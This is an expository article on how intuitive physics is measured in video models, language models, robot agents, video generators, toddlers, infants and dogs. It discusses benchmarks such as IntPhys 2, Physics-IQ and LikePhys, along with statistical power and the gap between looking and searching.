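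That test, *IntPhys 2*, keeps the balanced sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path with or without a brick obstacle, and either changes course or rolls straight on. Each outcome is possible in one setting and impossible in the other. The scenes are much more realistic than in the original, with shadows, textures and cluttered backgrounds. Part of the scene is always hidden at some point, often because the camera moves away and comes back. Objects also stay hidden for longer than in earlier benchmarks.

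| Model | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set | Original IntPhys |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 57.5% | 56.4% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.6% | 56.1% | 56.4% |
| V-JEPA | 53.8% | 54.7% | 98.3% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 53.8% | 53.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 53.8% | 53.2% | Not tested |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 52.3% | 52.1% | 55.8% |
| Qwen-VL 2.5 | 52.3% | 49.1% | Not tested |
| Cosmos-4B | 49.4% | 48.8% | 85.4% |
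| People | 96.4% | 92.4% | Not comparable |

People did well even though they rated each video without seeing its match, which is harder than comparing pairs, as the surprise scores in the table do. Three people rated each video and the majority answer counted, which would have removed some careless mistakes. People had made many more errors on the original IntPhys, which Meta's researchers attribute to its artificial rising screens. The more natural scenes therefore seem to have made the test easier for people but harder for models.

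The last column complicates the earlier claim about predicting representations. Meta's researchers class Cosmos-4B as a pixel predictor because it predicts a compressed code designed for rebuilding the picture. It scored 85% on the original test, close to V-JEPA 2's 87%. So a model doesn't need V-JEPA's kind of learned representation to do well on IntPhys, and VideoMAEv2's poor result may have been due more to that model than to predicting pixels.

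It is less clear why V-JEPA fell from 98% to 54%. It may have relied on something specific to the simple scenes of IntPhys, or it may have learned that objects persist but be unable to apply this in a ten-second video because it can process only a few seconds at once. Meta's researchers emphasize the memory limit. Camera movement can't be the whole problem, since both V-JEPA models did better with a moving camera than with a fixed one. IntPhys 2 both lengthened the hidden period and made the scenes more realistic, so deciding between these explanations would require testing each change separately, with longer hidden periods in simple scenes and short ones in realistic scenes.

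The multimodal models were also sensitive to details that have nothing to do with physics. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better when asked to answer "yes" or "no" than when asked to answer 1 or 0, and Qwen-VL 2.5 could not follow the 1-or-0 format. Most of the models did worse when given more frames. In a small calibration set, Meta's researchers rendered each scene three times with nearly invisible differences, such as the shape of a cloud, and found that these could change a model's answer.

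### How many pairs a benchmark needs

Most of the IntPhys 2 scores are within a few points of 50%, so we need to know how small a difference from guessing the test can detect. The usual standard is a 5% risk of a false alarm if the model is guessing, and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). The number of pairs needed is

n = [1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

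where p₀ is the accuracy of guessing and p₁ is the model's true accuracy. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. For a model that is right 54% of the time,

n = (1.96 × 0.500 + 0.84 × 0.498)² ÷ 0.04² = 1.398² ÷ 0.0016 ≈ 1,220

IntPhys 2 has 506 pairs in its main set and 172 in its held-out set.

| Pairs | Lowest score that differs significantly from 50% | True accuracy detected 80% of the time |
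|---|---|---|
| 172 (held-out set) | 57.5% | 60.6% |
| 506 (main set) | 54.4% | 56.2% |
| 1,220 | 52.8% | 54.0% |

With 506 pairs, a model whose true accuracy is 54% would pass the significance test only about 44% of the time. Telling apart two models with accuracies of 50% and 54% would take about 2,450 pairs, or fewer if the models tended to fail on the same pairs.

The calculation treats pairs as independent, but they aren't quite, because each scene produces two. As in the original IntPhys, a model that doesn't keep track of hidden objects will tend to get one pair right and the other wrong. Its score would then vary less than coin tosses do, making a small real difference easier to detect. If some feature of a scene instead makes the model get both pairs right or both wrong, the test would need more than 1,220 pairs.

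Meta's researchers ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run for each column of the main set. If 12 models guessed independently on 506 pairs, the best score would average 53.6%. V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 each got 53.8%, so their scores give no reason to think that either did more than guess.

V-JEPA 2 is probably a little better than chance. Its score of 57.5% corresponds to 291 correct pairs out of 506, and the best of a dozen random guessers would get that many less than 1% of the time. Its 56.4% on the held-out set is a cleaner measurement because it came from a single run with settings already chosen, but 172 pairs are too few to confirm such a small difference from chance.

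V-JEPA 2 also got 75% on continuity with a moving camera. The percentages imply that this subset had 68 pairs, so the model got 51 right, which is hard to attribute to luck even for the best of several hundred results. But it got only 58% on continuity with a fixed camera. The two subsets use somewhat different scenes, and one may contain a cue that the other lacks. Meta's researchers sensibly warn against relying on subset scores, but this result is worth retesting with more pairs.

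### Training on a child's view

The models may have scored this way because they learned from videos unlike what infants see, such as edited tutorials. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, from New York University, tested this by training V-JEPA on SAYCam, 472 hours of video from cameras worn on the heads of three children between 6 and 32 months old. It compared this model with three others on IntPhys 2.

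| Model | Training video | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | SAYCam | 50% |
| V-JEPA 2 | More than 1.7 million hours, mostly from the internet | 52% |
| VideoMAE | SAYCam | 53% |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of instructional video | 54% |

The team concludes that changing the amount and kind of video may not be enough, and that models may also need information about actions, as when a child pushes an object and watches it move. This might be true, but the experiment gives it little support. By the calculation above, none of the four scores differs significantly from 50%, and they differ even less from each other. The results rule out a large benefit from training on 1.7 million hours, at least on this test, but they can't show that the kind of video makes no difference.

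There is also a floor effect. The fourth model had clearly learned something, since it scored above 70% on every property of the original IntPhys after training on 128 hours, but its IntPhys 2 score reflected almost none of that learning. If no model with a short memory can handle the longer hidden periods in IntPhys 2, all such models will score near 50% however good their training was. A test of the team's question would have to be easy enough that some training data would let a model succeed.

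SAYCam is a limited stand-in for an infant's experience. The team notes that it contains far less visual input than a child receives and no record of the child's own movements. It also starts at six months, when children are already older than the infants tested in the rotating-screen experiments.

### Surprise in the wrong place

All of these scores average a model's error over the whole picture. To get their local scores, Xu and Cai marked the first frame in which the possible and impossible videos differed, and then the patches that differed in each later frame. If a ball was missing from where it should have been, the patches covering that spot counted as the violation region. They computed the surprise score twice, once over all the patches after that first frame and once over the violation region alone.

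The 150 pairs mentioned earlier come from the set that Piloto and colleagues made for PLATO. The model was a V-JEPA trained on BabyView, another collection of head-camera video from young children. The table compares the model's two scores.

| | Right in the violation region | Wrong in the violation region |
|---|---|---|
| Right over the whole picture | 47 | 19 |
| Wrong over the whole picture | 24 | 60 |

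Of the 66 pairs that the usual score counts as correct, 19 had a higher error for the possible video in the very place where the physics went wrong. To see how this can happen, we can split the whole-picture score into two parts:

S(whole) = f × S(violation) + (1 − f) × S(elsewhere)

where f is the share of patches in the violation region. In one of the 19 pairs, S(whole) was 0.0007 and S(violation) was −0.032. Suppose that the violation covered 5% of the patches, a figure invented for illustration. Then S(elsewhere) must have been (0.0007 + 0.05 × 0.032) ÷ 0.95, or about 0.0024. The difference in the background was 13 times smaller than the difference at the violation, but it covered 19 times as many patches, so it decided the result.

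The background can have an effect even though it looks the same in both videos, because V-JEPA's encoder combines information from all the patches. The representation of an empty wall can therefore change slightly depending on whether there is a ball in front of it. This difference could be an effect of the violation that has spread to other patches. The local score excludes such effects, so it can miss some real sensitivity as well as remove noise.

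The local score doesn't solve the problem of the patterned ball either. If a ball is harder to predict than an empty floor, the extra error will be in exactly the patches that differ between the videos. Xu and Cai show an IntPhys pair in which three models had higher error in the violation region for the possible video, perhaps because an object was moving there, while nothing moved there in the impossible video. Balanced sets of four address this problem and local scores address the background, so a careful test would use both.

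The counts in the table were taken after 10,000 of about 83,000 training steps, when the model was right on 44% of pairs by the usual score and 47% by the local one. At that point it had no clear ability to measure. The two scores agreed on about 89% of pairs before training, 59% at 12,000 steps, and 89% again at the end, when accuracy was still near 50%. Agreement between the scores is therefore not evidence of understanding, since it was just as high before the model was trained.

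The scoring method can still change the conclusion about a model. On continuity, the small SAYCam model from the previous experiment, trained on video from a child's view, got about 80% with the usual score and 54% with the local one. The flagship V-JEPA model got about 68% and 73%, respectively. The small model therefore looks better than the flagship by the usual score but worse by the local one.

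### Color changes and teleporting objects

Another way to find out what raises a model's error is to show it a change that breaks no law of motion. *LeWorldModel* (March 2026) reports such a test of a small video model in three simulated tasks: moving between two rooms, pushing a block, and moving a cube with a robot arm. The model receives the video and the action being taken, and predicts the representation of the next frame. In some runs an object jumped to a random place, which no action could cause, and in others it suddenly changed color. The jumps raised the error significantly in all three tasks, while the color changes raised it less and not significantly.

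This is a useful control, because a model that reacts to any abrupt change should react to both. But a significant result for one change and a nonsignificant result for the other doesn't show that the model's responses to them differ, and the developers report no direct comparison. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) makes that comparison with 100 matched events per task. LeWorldModel's response to a jump was 2.5 times its response to a color change in the block task, 1.9 times in the cube task, and only 1.3 times in the two-room task. A new model introduced in the paper had ratios of 3.4, 3.0 and 7.5 in the same three tasks.

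These ratios depend partly on arbitrary choices, since a longer jump or a subtler color change would raise them without any change in the model. In the block task, the color change affected the goal area rather than an object that moves, so the two changes were also in different places. *No Gaussian Required* (2026) points out a further problem with ratios that divide the error after a jump by a model's normal error. A model with almost no error on ordinary video can have a very large ratio without understanding motion any better. Hristov and colleagues likewise compare raw errors only within a single model.

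It is also not entirely clear how a model should respond to a color change. Real objects rarely change color in an instant, and both GRASP and IntPhys 2 include changes of an object's appearance among their violations. A large response to a color change would therefore count as a failure in LeWorldModel's test but a success in theirs. The comparison can show whether a model's error is more sensitive to motion than to appearance. That is useful to know about a model that plans movements, but it doesn't show whether the model can distinguish possible events from impossible ones.

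### Newer results on IntPhys 2

The multimodal models in the June 2025 table are now several generations old, so their scores shouldn't be taken as the level of current models. Testers have also improved how they score such models. A model that answers "possible" every time gets 50%, the same score expected from random guessing. *From Priors to Perception* (2026) therefore reports the gap between a model's accuracy on possible and impossible videos, which would be 100 points for such a model. *PhysMRV* (2026) averages the two accuracies, so favoring one answer brings no advantage. Both papers still give the model only a small sample of each video, 16 frames in the first and one frame per second in the second.

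*PhiZero* (2026) compares the likelihood that a model assigns to each video in a pair, as Riochet and colleagues had suggested, instead of asking the model questions. The model also needs a text description of the scene, so *PhiZero* uses the same description for all four videos in a set to keep the text from giving away the answer. Meta's *Leaderboard* keeps the answers for the held-out videos private and is the only way to get a score on them, which makes it harder for the test to leak into training data.

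The most informative new scores, from June 2026, come from Punzo, Caselli and colleagues' *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*. They trained a small additional network, called a probe, to label videos as possible or impossible from the internal representations of existing video models, rather than measuring surprise. They left the video models unchanged. They trained the probe on 151 IntPhys 2 scenes and tested it on 51 others. A scene counted as correct only if both possible videos scored as more plausible than both impossible ones. Random scores would meet this standard in one scene out of six, or about 17%.

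| Model | Simple probe on averaged representation | Probe that can track changes over time |
|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE | 31.4% | 73.9% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6% | 66.0% |
| V-JEPA | 48.4% | 64.7% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 36.6% | 58.8% |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 51.0% | 58.8% |
| LTX-Video | 49.7% | 48.4% |

All of these scores are well above 17%, so the models' representations contain information that separates possible from impossible videos, even in scenes where surprise scores are close to chance. Low surprise scores are therefore poor evidence that the information is missing. The table also doesn't support the idea that this information depends on V-JEPA's way of learning, because VideoMAE, which reconstructs pixels, scored highest. With only 51 test scenes, though, the order of the models means little. V-JEPA 2's score had a standard deviation of 11.8 points across three training runs of the probe, and each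 score is for the model's best-performing layer.

But the probe was given about 600 videos already labeled as possible or impossible, whereas V-JEPA gets no labels in a surprise test. Suppose a model's representation records what an object looked like before and after the camera turned away, but the model doesn't expect the two to match. A probe could still learn from the labels that a mismatch means "impossible." The model would then have remembered how the object looked, but the rule that it shouldn't change would have come from the labels. Meltzoff and Moore raised the same possibility about infants, who might remember a box without believing that it still exists. Punzo and colleagues claim only that the information can be decoded, and they say their scores aren't comparable with earlier ones.

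## Children who look longer but search in the wrong place

Surprise scores and probes can give conflicting results for the same video model, and developmental psychologists have a similar, older problem. In looking experiments, four-month-olds seem to know that a ball can't fall through a shelf. But when an experimenter asks two-year-olds to find a ball that has fallen toward a hidden shelf, they often search below the shelf.

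### The ball and the hidden shelf

In *Predicting the Outcomes of Physical Events*, Hood, Carey and Prasada (2000) turned a 1992 looking experiment by Spelke and colleagues into a search task. In the original, four-month-olds first saw an object fall to a stage floor. The experimenters then added a shelf above the floor and dropped the object behind a screen. The infants looked longer when the object turned up on the floor than on the shelf, even though they had seen it land on the floor before.

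In the search version, 30 two-year-olds watched a ball fall behind a screen and land on the floor three times. The experimenter then put in the shelf, placed one cup on it and another below it, and dropped the ball behind the screen again, this time into the upper cup. Only 12 of the 30 children reached for that cup. Another 30 children, who had seen no ball fall and had to guess, chose the upper cup 25 times, probably because it was easier to reach. So seeing the ball land on the floor had drawn children away from the cup they would otherwise have preferred.

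Three more experiments changed features that might have made the task hard. Two used a toy frog that fell behind a column with an upper and a lower window, while the ends of the shelf stayed in view. The other used a toy that rolled across a stage, and children only had to point.

| Task | Correct at 2 years | Correct at 2½ years |
|---|---|---|
| Shelf and two cups | 40% | 93% |
| Two windows, shelf added after three falls | 20% | Not tested |
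| Two windows, shelf taken away after three falls | 0% | Not tested |
| Rolling toy, first trial with a barrier | 47% | 75% |
| Two windows, no earlier falls | 45% | Not tested |

Guessing would give 50% in each task, so the score of zero is striking. All 12 of those children searched the upper window, even though the shelf that could have held the frog there was gone. In the two conditions with earlier falls, 24 of 27 children searched where they had seen the frog land before. This habit could hide knowledge of solidity, but it can't explain the result in the last row, where children had seen no earlier falls. Those children also didn't improve over four trials, though they saw the answer each time. However, they had just played a round in which they could only guess which window hid the frog, and they may have kept guessing.

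Two-year-olds did better in the rolling-toy experiment than its first trial suggests. Over both barrier trials, they pointed to the near side of the stage, where the barrier would stop the toy, about 57% of the time, compared with 26% without a barrier. For the older children, the figures were about 68% and 26%. The younger group's difference just missed statistical significance, and Hood and colleagues had to test 34 two-year-olds to get 16 who could complete the task without always favoring one side. Still, these children seem to have taken some account of the barrier.

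### The ball behind four doors

In *Where's the ball?* (2000), Berthier and colleagues rolled a ball behind a screen with four doors. A wall behind the screen stopped the ball, and its top stuck out above the screen to mark the right door. Only three-year-olds chose that door reliably. Younger children could find a toy when the experimenter hid it by opening a door and putting it inside, so they understood the game and could work the doors.

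Keen and Shutts (2007), in *Object and event representation in toddlers*, review attempts to find out why toddlers search in the wrong place. In the most informative experiment, Mash and colleagues (2003) let two-year-olds watch the ball roll and stop against the wall before lowering the screen. The children had seen where the ball was, so they didn't need to reason about solidity to find it. Even so, only 2 of 18 did better than chance, compared with none in the original task. Failure on the original task is therefore poor evidence that two-year-olds don't understand solidity.

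Recordings of their eye movements suggest a simpler problem. Two-year-olds who followed the ball and kept their eyes on the place where it disappeared usually found it, but those who glanced away before opening a door usually lost track of it. They looked at the wall on only 20% of trials, and on those trials they were right 25% of the time, the rate expected from guessing among four doors. Wrapping the wall in flashing red lights or making the ball hit it with a loud clunk barely helped.

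A direct sign of the object itself did help. Children almost always chose correctly when a window in the door let them see a pompom on the toy car's antenna. When they saw the wall through the window instead, their choices were back at chance.

### What the rival explanations predict

Psychologists have proposed several explanations for the gap between looking and searching, and they make different predictions.

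| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The demands of searching hide real competence | Children will search correctly once the extra demands are gone |
| Representations of hidden objects vary in strength, and searching needs stronger ones | Strengthening the representation will increase searching |
| Looking only requires noticing that an outcome is wrong, while searching requires predicting it | Children will react to a wrong outcome but show no sign of having expected the right one |
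| Researchers have over-interpreted looking | Longer looking will disappear once novelty and other confounds are controlled |

Hood and colleagues also consider a statistical explanation. A looking experiment compares how long an infant watches two events, while a search task may record only one right or wrong choice and so can easily miss weak knowledge. They doubt that this is the full explanation, because children also failed tasks with several trials.

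These findings support the distinction between noticing and predicting. An infant who is shown the ball under the shelf sees the whole event and only has to judge whether its parts fit together. A child who has to find the ball must decide in advance that the shelf matters and work out where the ball will stop. In a study by Spelke and a colleague, two-year-olds said it looked silly when an object left a cliff at speed and fell straight down, but when asked to predict where it would land, they chose the spot directly below the edge.

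Infants and two-year-olds may perform differently just because the two groups differ, so in 2003 Hood, Cole-Davies and Dias tested both looking and searching in the same children. According to Keen and Shutts, children of two and a half looked longer when the ball turned up on the wrong side of the wall, yet failed to find it when they had to search. But the ball had always rolled from the same direction, so when it turned up on the wrong side it was also on a new side, and novelty alone could explain the longer looking.

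Mash and colleagues removed this confound in 2006 by rolling the ball from both directions. Two-year-olds watched a puppet open a door, and on most trials it chose the correct one and found the ball. On the test trials, the puppet found nothing. Children looked longer when it found nothing behind the correct door than behind a wrong one, which suggests they expected the ball there. The experimenter then lifted the screen to show the ball either beside the wall or beyond it, and looking times did not differ between the two outcomes.

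Keen and Shutts take the reaction to the empty door as evidence that two-year-olds can predict where the ball will be. Such prediction would count against the idea that two-year-olds only notice wrong outcomes, but the children might have worked out where the ball should be only after seeing the empty space beside the wall. They had also seen the puppet find the ball beside the wall on ten trials, so they could have learned to expect it there without thinking about solidity.

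Children's looking did not differ when the screen went up, which is a problem for the looking evidence because that comparison is the closest to the infant experiments. Keen and Shutts suggest that children already knew from the empty door that the ball was missing and so were no longer surprised. This is plausible, but someone who thinks psychologists over-interpret looking would predict the same result.

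Another experiment asked two-year-olds to stand a small doll on the ramp where it could catch the ball. They placed it correctly 49% of the time when they could see the whole ramp and 32% when a screen hid most of it. Keen and Shutts conclude that children can predict where the ball will stop if they don't have to imagine the layout. But even with a narrow target on a long ramp, a child who had learned from the demonstration to put the doll beside the wall, and then picked a side at random, would also be right about half the time. The most common mistake is consistent with this, since children put the doll right beside the wall but on the wrong side.

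### Familiar and novel objects in the dark

Munakata and colleagues' graded account, in which representations strengthen with experience, is easier to test with younger infants. If it is right, infants should search more for a familiar hidden object than for a new one. This is a risky prediction because infants usually prefer new things.

Shinskey and Munakata, in *Familiarity Breeds Searching*, tested it with 24 seven-month-olds. The experimenters first offered each infant the same clay object repeatedly, until the infant stopped reaching for it or had seen it 24 times. They then presented either that object or a new one, and either left the lights on or turned them off before the infant could reach. Darkness hid the object without a cloth or lid that the infant would have to remove.

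| | Reached for familiar object | Reached for novel object |
|---|---|---|
| Lights on | 39% of trials | 88% of trials |
| Lights off | 32% of trials | 20% of trials |

The preference reversed in the dark, as predicted. Reaching for the familiar object in the dark more than doubled over the four trials, while reaching for novel objects did not change. An ordinary familiarity preference probably doesn't explain this, since the same infants strongly preferred novel objects when they could see them.

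The result fits the graded account well but doesn't rule out other explanations. Shinskey and Munakata acknowledge that infants might fully understand object permanence and simply remember new objects less well, or need more effort to keep them in mind. But they argue that each added explanation like this makes the competence account less informative. The result could also reflect habit, since infants had many chances to practice reaching for the familiar object and seeing it just before the lights went out could have prompted them to reach again.

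The graded account also has to be extended somewhat to explain two-year-olds' errors in the four-door task. The children searched eagerly and stopped when they found the ball, so they clearly remembered that it existed. Hood and colleagues argue that such children have formed no representation of where the ball stopped, rather than a weak one. The eye-movement results fit the graded account better. Children lost track of the right door after looking away once, as we would expect if their memory of the location were weak.

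### A container that distracted dogs

Animal research has a clearer case of how subjects can fail a task despite having the ability it is meant to test. In the invisible displacement task, the experimenter puts a reward in a movable container, leaves the reward at a hiding place and shows the animal the empty container. Dogs often fail to search the hiding place because they follow the container instead of the reward. A 2014 study cited by Voudouris and colleagues found that using such a container lowered dogs' performance even when the displacement was visible.

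That comparison is useful because it keeps the distracting container but removes the hidden movement, much as Mash and colleagues kept the doors but let children see the ball stop. Finding that dogs had been distracted only removed the evidence against object permanence; the evidence for it came from several other kinds of task, in which dogs found hidden objects.

### Asking a language model and reading its probabilities

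Language models show a similar gap. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on tasks unrelated to physics. In one task, they compared the probabilities that a model gave to "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs." They also asked the model which sentence in such a pair was more grammatical. The models generally did better when scored by probabilities, which contained a distinction that their answers often missed.

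For tasks scored as right or wrong, the size of this "demand gap" is

gap = ln[a ÷ (1 − a)] − ln[b ÷ (1 − b)]

where a is accuracy on the less demanding version and b is accuracy on the more demanding one. Suppose that a small model gets 80% and 50%, and a large one gets 90% and 80%. Their gaps are 1.39 and 0.81, respectively. Hu and Frank found this pattern of larger gaps in smaller models for grammar, for predicting the last word of a passage and for completing number patterns. The trend was not significant for trick arithmetic problems. One model also showed its abilities earlier in training when they used the less demanding tests.

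Some of the gap may come from lucky guesses rather than hidden knowledge. In one trick problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. A model choosing at random between the correct price for the coat, $1.50, and the tempting wrong one would be right half the time, but it would almost never write $1.50 by luck. The grammar test avoids this difference because both versions offer two options, so it is the best evidence that asking the question hides knowledge. However, it also has the weakest statistical support for larger gaps in smaller models (p = .046).

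These models are old, and if the trend continues, much larger ones should have less trouble with such simple questions. The distinction still matters for tests of physical reasoning, for instance when the likelihood a video generator assigns to a clip is inconsistent with the footage it produces.

### Agents that have to act

Tests in which an AI agent has to go and find something are closer to the toddlers' task. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) introduced a small simulated arena for giving AI agents tasks from animal research. A later paper, also called *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023), describes 900 tests in ten levels. In the level on object permanence and working memory, rewards disappear behind other objects, and the agent has to move through the arena to reach them.

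An agent can fail such a test because it steers badly, and chance performance is no longer simply 50%. The 2023 paper therefore supplies agents that move at random as a baseline, much as video tests use untrained networks. An agent can also succeed without object permanence. If it always heads for the last place where it saw a reward, it would find many hidden rewards even if it didn't expect them to still be there.

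*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) deals with both problems using a set of more than 13,000 object-permanence tests. The paper also includes artificial agents built to mislead the tester. "Achilles heel" agents have object permanence but are weak in some other way, while "fraudster" agents lack it but behave as if they had it. Because the researchers built these agents, they know which ones have object permanence and can check whether a method of inference identifies them correctly. Researchers who study infants can't do this. Having many variants of the test also helps, because if an agent fails whenever the route is long, even with the reward in plain view, its failures on long routes to hidden rewards are little evidence that it lacks object permanence.

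Language models can now act too. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis had them control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. Each model practiced each of ten tasks for five episodes, then attempted it in ten new scenes, carrying over only the notes and code it had written. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

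The results varied widely by task. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode without disturbing a package, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every attempt at the tasks with a toy piano and an abacus, and at fitting a part onto a moving cart. But across all models, only 5 of 90 attempts to load a dish into a dishwasher succeeded, and no model had any laundry in the washing machine at the end.

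To put a plate in a rack, a model must know how the plate rests there, but it must also find the plate, grip it and move two arms without a collision. The score doesn't separate these abilities, so failure doesn't show that these models lack that knowledge. Similarly, a model that fails the chess task may have seen the checkmate but been unable to move the piece. By the same reasoning, success at the piano is good evidence that a model can control the robot's fingers but provides little evidence about its intuitive physics.

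In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) varied the demands directly by changing how models controlled robots. When models had to choose each movement of a robot arm, they completed at most 5.5% of kitchen tasks. They did far better when they supervised a separate network trained to move the arm. However, the two together usually did worse than the trained network alone, so much of the improvement came from that network. When another system handles part of a task, a better score may reflect that system's ability rather than a hidden ability in the model.

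### What may be concluded from a gap

A gap between measures shows that one task requires something the other doesn't, and that the subject has trouble with it. It doesn't show which measure is right, because the easier test may reveal real knowledge or may have a confound that lets the subject pass without that knowledge.

Researchers can test whether physical knowledge is what's missing by removing the need for it while keeping the task's other demands, as Mash and colleagues did by letting children see the ball stop. A tester could ask the humanoid's model to describe how the plate should sit in the rack, and separately have it put a simple block into a marked slot of the same size. If the model described the plate's position correctly but missed the slot, it would probably be failing at control.

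Results are harder to interpret when the experimenter helps the subject. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese news report on another robot test, describes a language model that recognized a pot but gripped it awkwardly. When told to hold the pot by its handles, the model lifted it with both hands. The report concludes that such models lack physical common sense. But the improvement is consistent with either of two explanations: the hint may have supplied knowledge the model lacked, or it may have prompted the model to use knowledge it already had.

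The pompom has a similar limitation, since it helped two-year-olds by showing them where the car was, so they didn't need to use the wall. Their failure to find the car behind the four doors doesn't show that they lack knowledge of solidity, because they also fail when the task doesn't require that knowledge. But none of the changes that Keen and Shutts describe got two-year-olds to use the wall to find the right door, so their searches don't confirm the looking results either.

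## Video generators judged by the footage they produce

When a toddler searches for a ball behind a row of doors, the choice of door depends on where the child expects the ball to be, but also on the other demands of the task. Similarly, a video generator's footage depends both on what the model has learned about objects and on the other demands of producing video. Generators now make clips that look real, but this doesn't necessarily show that they have learned how objects behave. Researchers have tested whether they have by having generators continue films of real experiments. They have also measured the probability a generator assigns to possible and impossible videos, and the two methods don't always give the same result.

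### Continuing a filmed experiment

In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) introduced a benchmark called Physics-IQ. They set up 66 real experiments, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, and filmed each one twice with three fixed cameras. Each video lasts eight seconds. The generator receives the first three seconds, or only the last frame of them if it can't take video as input, and has to produce the remaining five. Most generators also receive a text description that doesn't reveal the outcome. In the domino experiment, the last frame provided shows the first domino tipping but not yet touching the second.

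The scoring program marks every pixel that changes from one frame to the next, in both the real and the generated video, and calculates

overlap = area that moves in both videos ÷ area that moves in either

If a real ball crosses 100 pixels and the generated ball crosses 80, with 60 pixels in common, the two cross 120 different pixels in total and the overlap is 60 ÷ 120 = 0.5. The program calculates overlap for the whole clip, frame by frame, and weighted by the amount of movement at each spot. A ball that takes the right path a second late scores well on the first measure and badly on the second. A fourth measure, the average squared difference between pixel values, picks up changes in color and texture.

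Two takes of the same experiment don't match perfectly either, so the second take sets the ceiling. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, an audit of the benchmark, write the score as

score = (A/A₀ + B/B₀ + C/C₀) ÷ 3 − (M − M₀)

where A, B and C are the three overlaps, M is the pixel difference, and A₀, B₀, C₀ and M₀ are the same quantities for the two real takes. A second real take scores 1, which the benchmark reports as 100. For the best system published before the audit, the calculation is

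(0.439/0.664 + 0.339/0.532 + 0.339/0.569) ÷ 3 − (0.005 − 0.002) ≈ 0.63

The pixel difference costs this system only 0.003, so its score depends almost entirely on where and when things move.

This makes the score very sensitive to the camera. Suppose a ball's path covers 5% of the picture. If the view drifts in the generated video, nearly every pixel changes, and the overlap for the whole clip can't be much above 0.05 even if the ball moves perfectly.

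### Realism and accuracy

To measure realism, Motamed and colleagues showed Gemini 1.5 Pro a real and a generated video of each experiment and asked which was generated. Gemini identified OpenAI's Sora videos only 55.6% of the time, close to chance, so they counted as the most realistic. Yet Sora had the lowest Physics-IQ score, 10.0. A version of Google's VideoPoet had the highest, 29.5, though Gemini identified its videos 77.3% of the time.

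Across the eight generators tested, the correlation between realism and accuracy was −0.46, which was not significant. Eight generators are too few to establish that the two are uncorrelated, which is how Motamed and colleagues describe them. The 95% interval runs from about −0.88 to 0.36, so the relationship could be anything from strongly negative to modestly positive. Sora alone accounts for much of the negative correlation. Its videos often cut to a different shot despite instructions to keep the camera still, and the score penalizes such cuts whether or not the physics is right.

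Realistic footage can still show impossible events. In one experiment, a burning match goes into a glass of water. The generator Runway Gen 3 produced a clip in which every frame looks convincing on its own, but a candle appears when the flame touches the water, and the match lights it.

### Results for 2026 generators

Those scores are now out of date, and the audit also found flaws in the test. Rädsch and colleagues judged the text descriptions of 69 of the 198 test videos unclear. One description did not say how fast a tennis ball was rolling toward a rubber duck, so even a person could not have predicted what would happen. Fifty-nine videos, including some of those 69, contained movement unrelated to the experiment, which generators could match or miss by luck.

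They rewrote the descriptions to specify a fixed camera and no extra events, removed the unrelated movement from the reference videos, and gave every video equal weight. They then tested six generators. Each generator produced the full set of videos four times, making each video from a single image.

| Generator | Original test | Revised test |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
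| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 26.5 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |

The two columns use different formulas, so only the order of the generators is comparable. Four of the 15 pairs of generators changed order. Wan 2.2 fell from first to third and lost the most points when the unrelated movement was gone, which suggests that some of its lead had come from matching that movement.

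Sora 2's result is harder to interpret as a measure of physical knowledge. Improving only the descriptions, while keeping the original formula and reference videos, raised its score from 12.7 to 25.3, largely because the camera moved less. The April 2026 scores in the table are also far below the 42.8 from a single run with the original descriptions in October 2025. By December, a run with the same descriptions scored 13.5. Rädsch and colleagues confirmed the drop but did not identify its cause. The drop is larger than the gap between the best and worst generators in either column, so scores for online services should be reported with the date of the run.

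None of the six generators scored close to a second real take. But a generator can also score low by producing a continuation that is physically possible but different from the filmed one. Physics-IQ is therefore better evidence of how accurately a generator predicts a particular outcome than of whether it breaks physical laws.

### Measuring likelihood instead

The alternative is to ask which videos a generator finds likely. Many generators are diffusion models, which learn by adding random noise to real videos and predicting what noise was added. They generate a new video by starting from noise and removing it step by step. Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues (2025), in *LikePhys*, use the same ability to compare existing videos:

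1. They render a possible and an impossible video with the same objects, textures, lighting and camera position. For example, a ball bounces normally in one and gains energy from the bounce in the other.
2. They add identical noise to both videos, at ten levels from slight to heavy.
3. The model predicts the noise in each video.
4. They average its prediction errors over the ten levels. A lower average serves as a sign that the model finds the video more likely.
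5. They count a mistake if the possible video's error is at least as high as the impossible one's.

The final score is the percentage of mistakes, so random guessing scores 50% and lower is better. The test covers 12 scenarios, including colliding balls, draped cloth, flowing water and moving shadows, with ten variations of each. Matching the videos should cancel out a model's preference for a particular visual style. The model doesn't have to produce any footage, so it can't be penalized for moving the camera.

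The noise-prediction error gives only a bound on a video's likelihood, and the bound may be tighter for one video in a pair than for the other. If the two errors are close, comparing them could therefore rank the videos in the wrong order.

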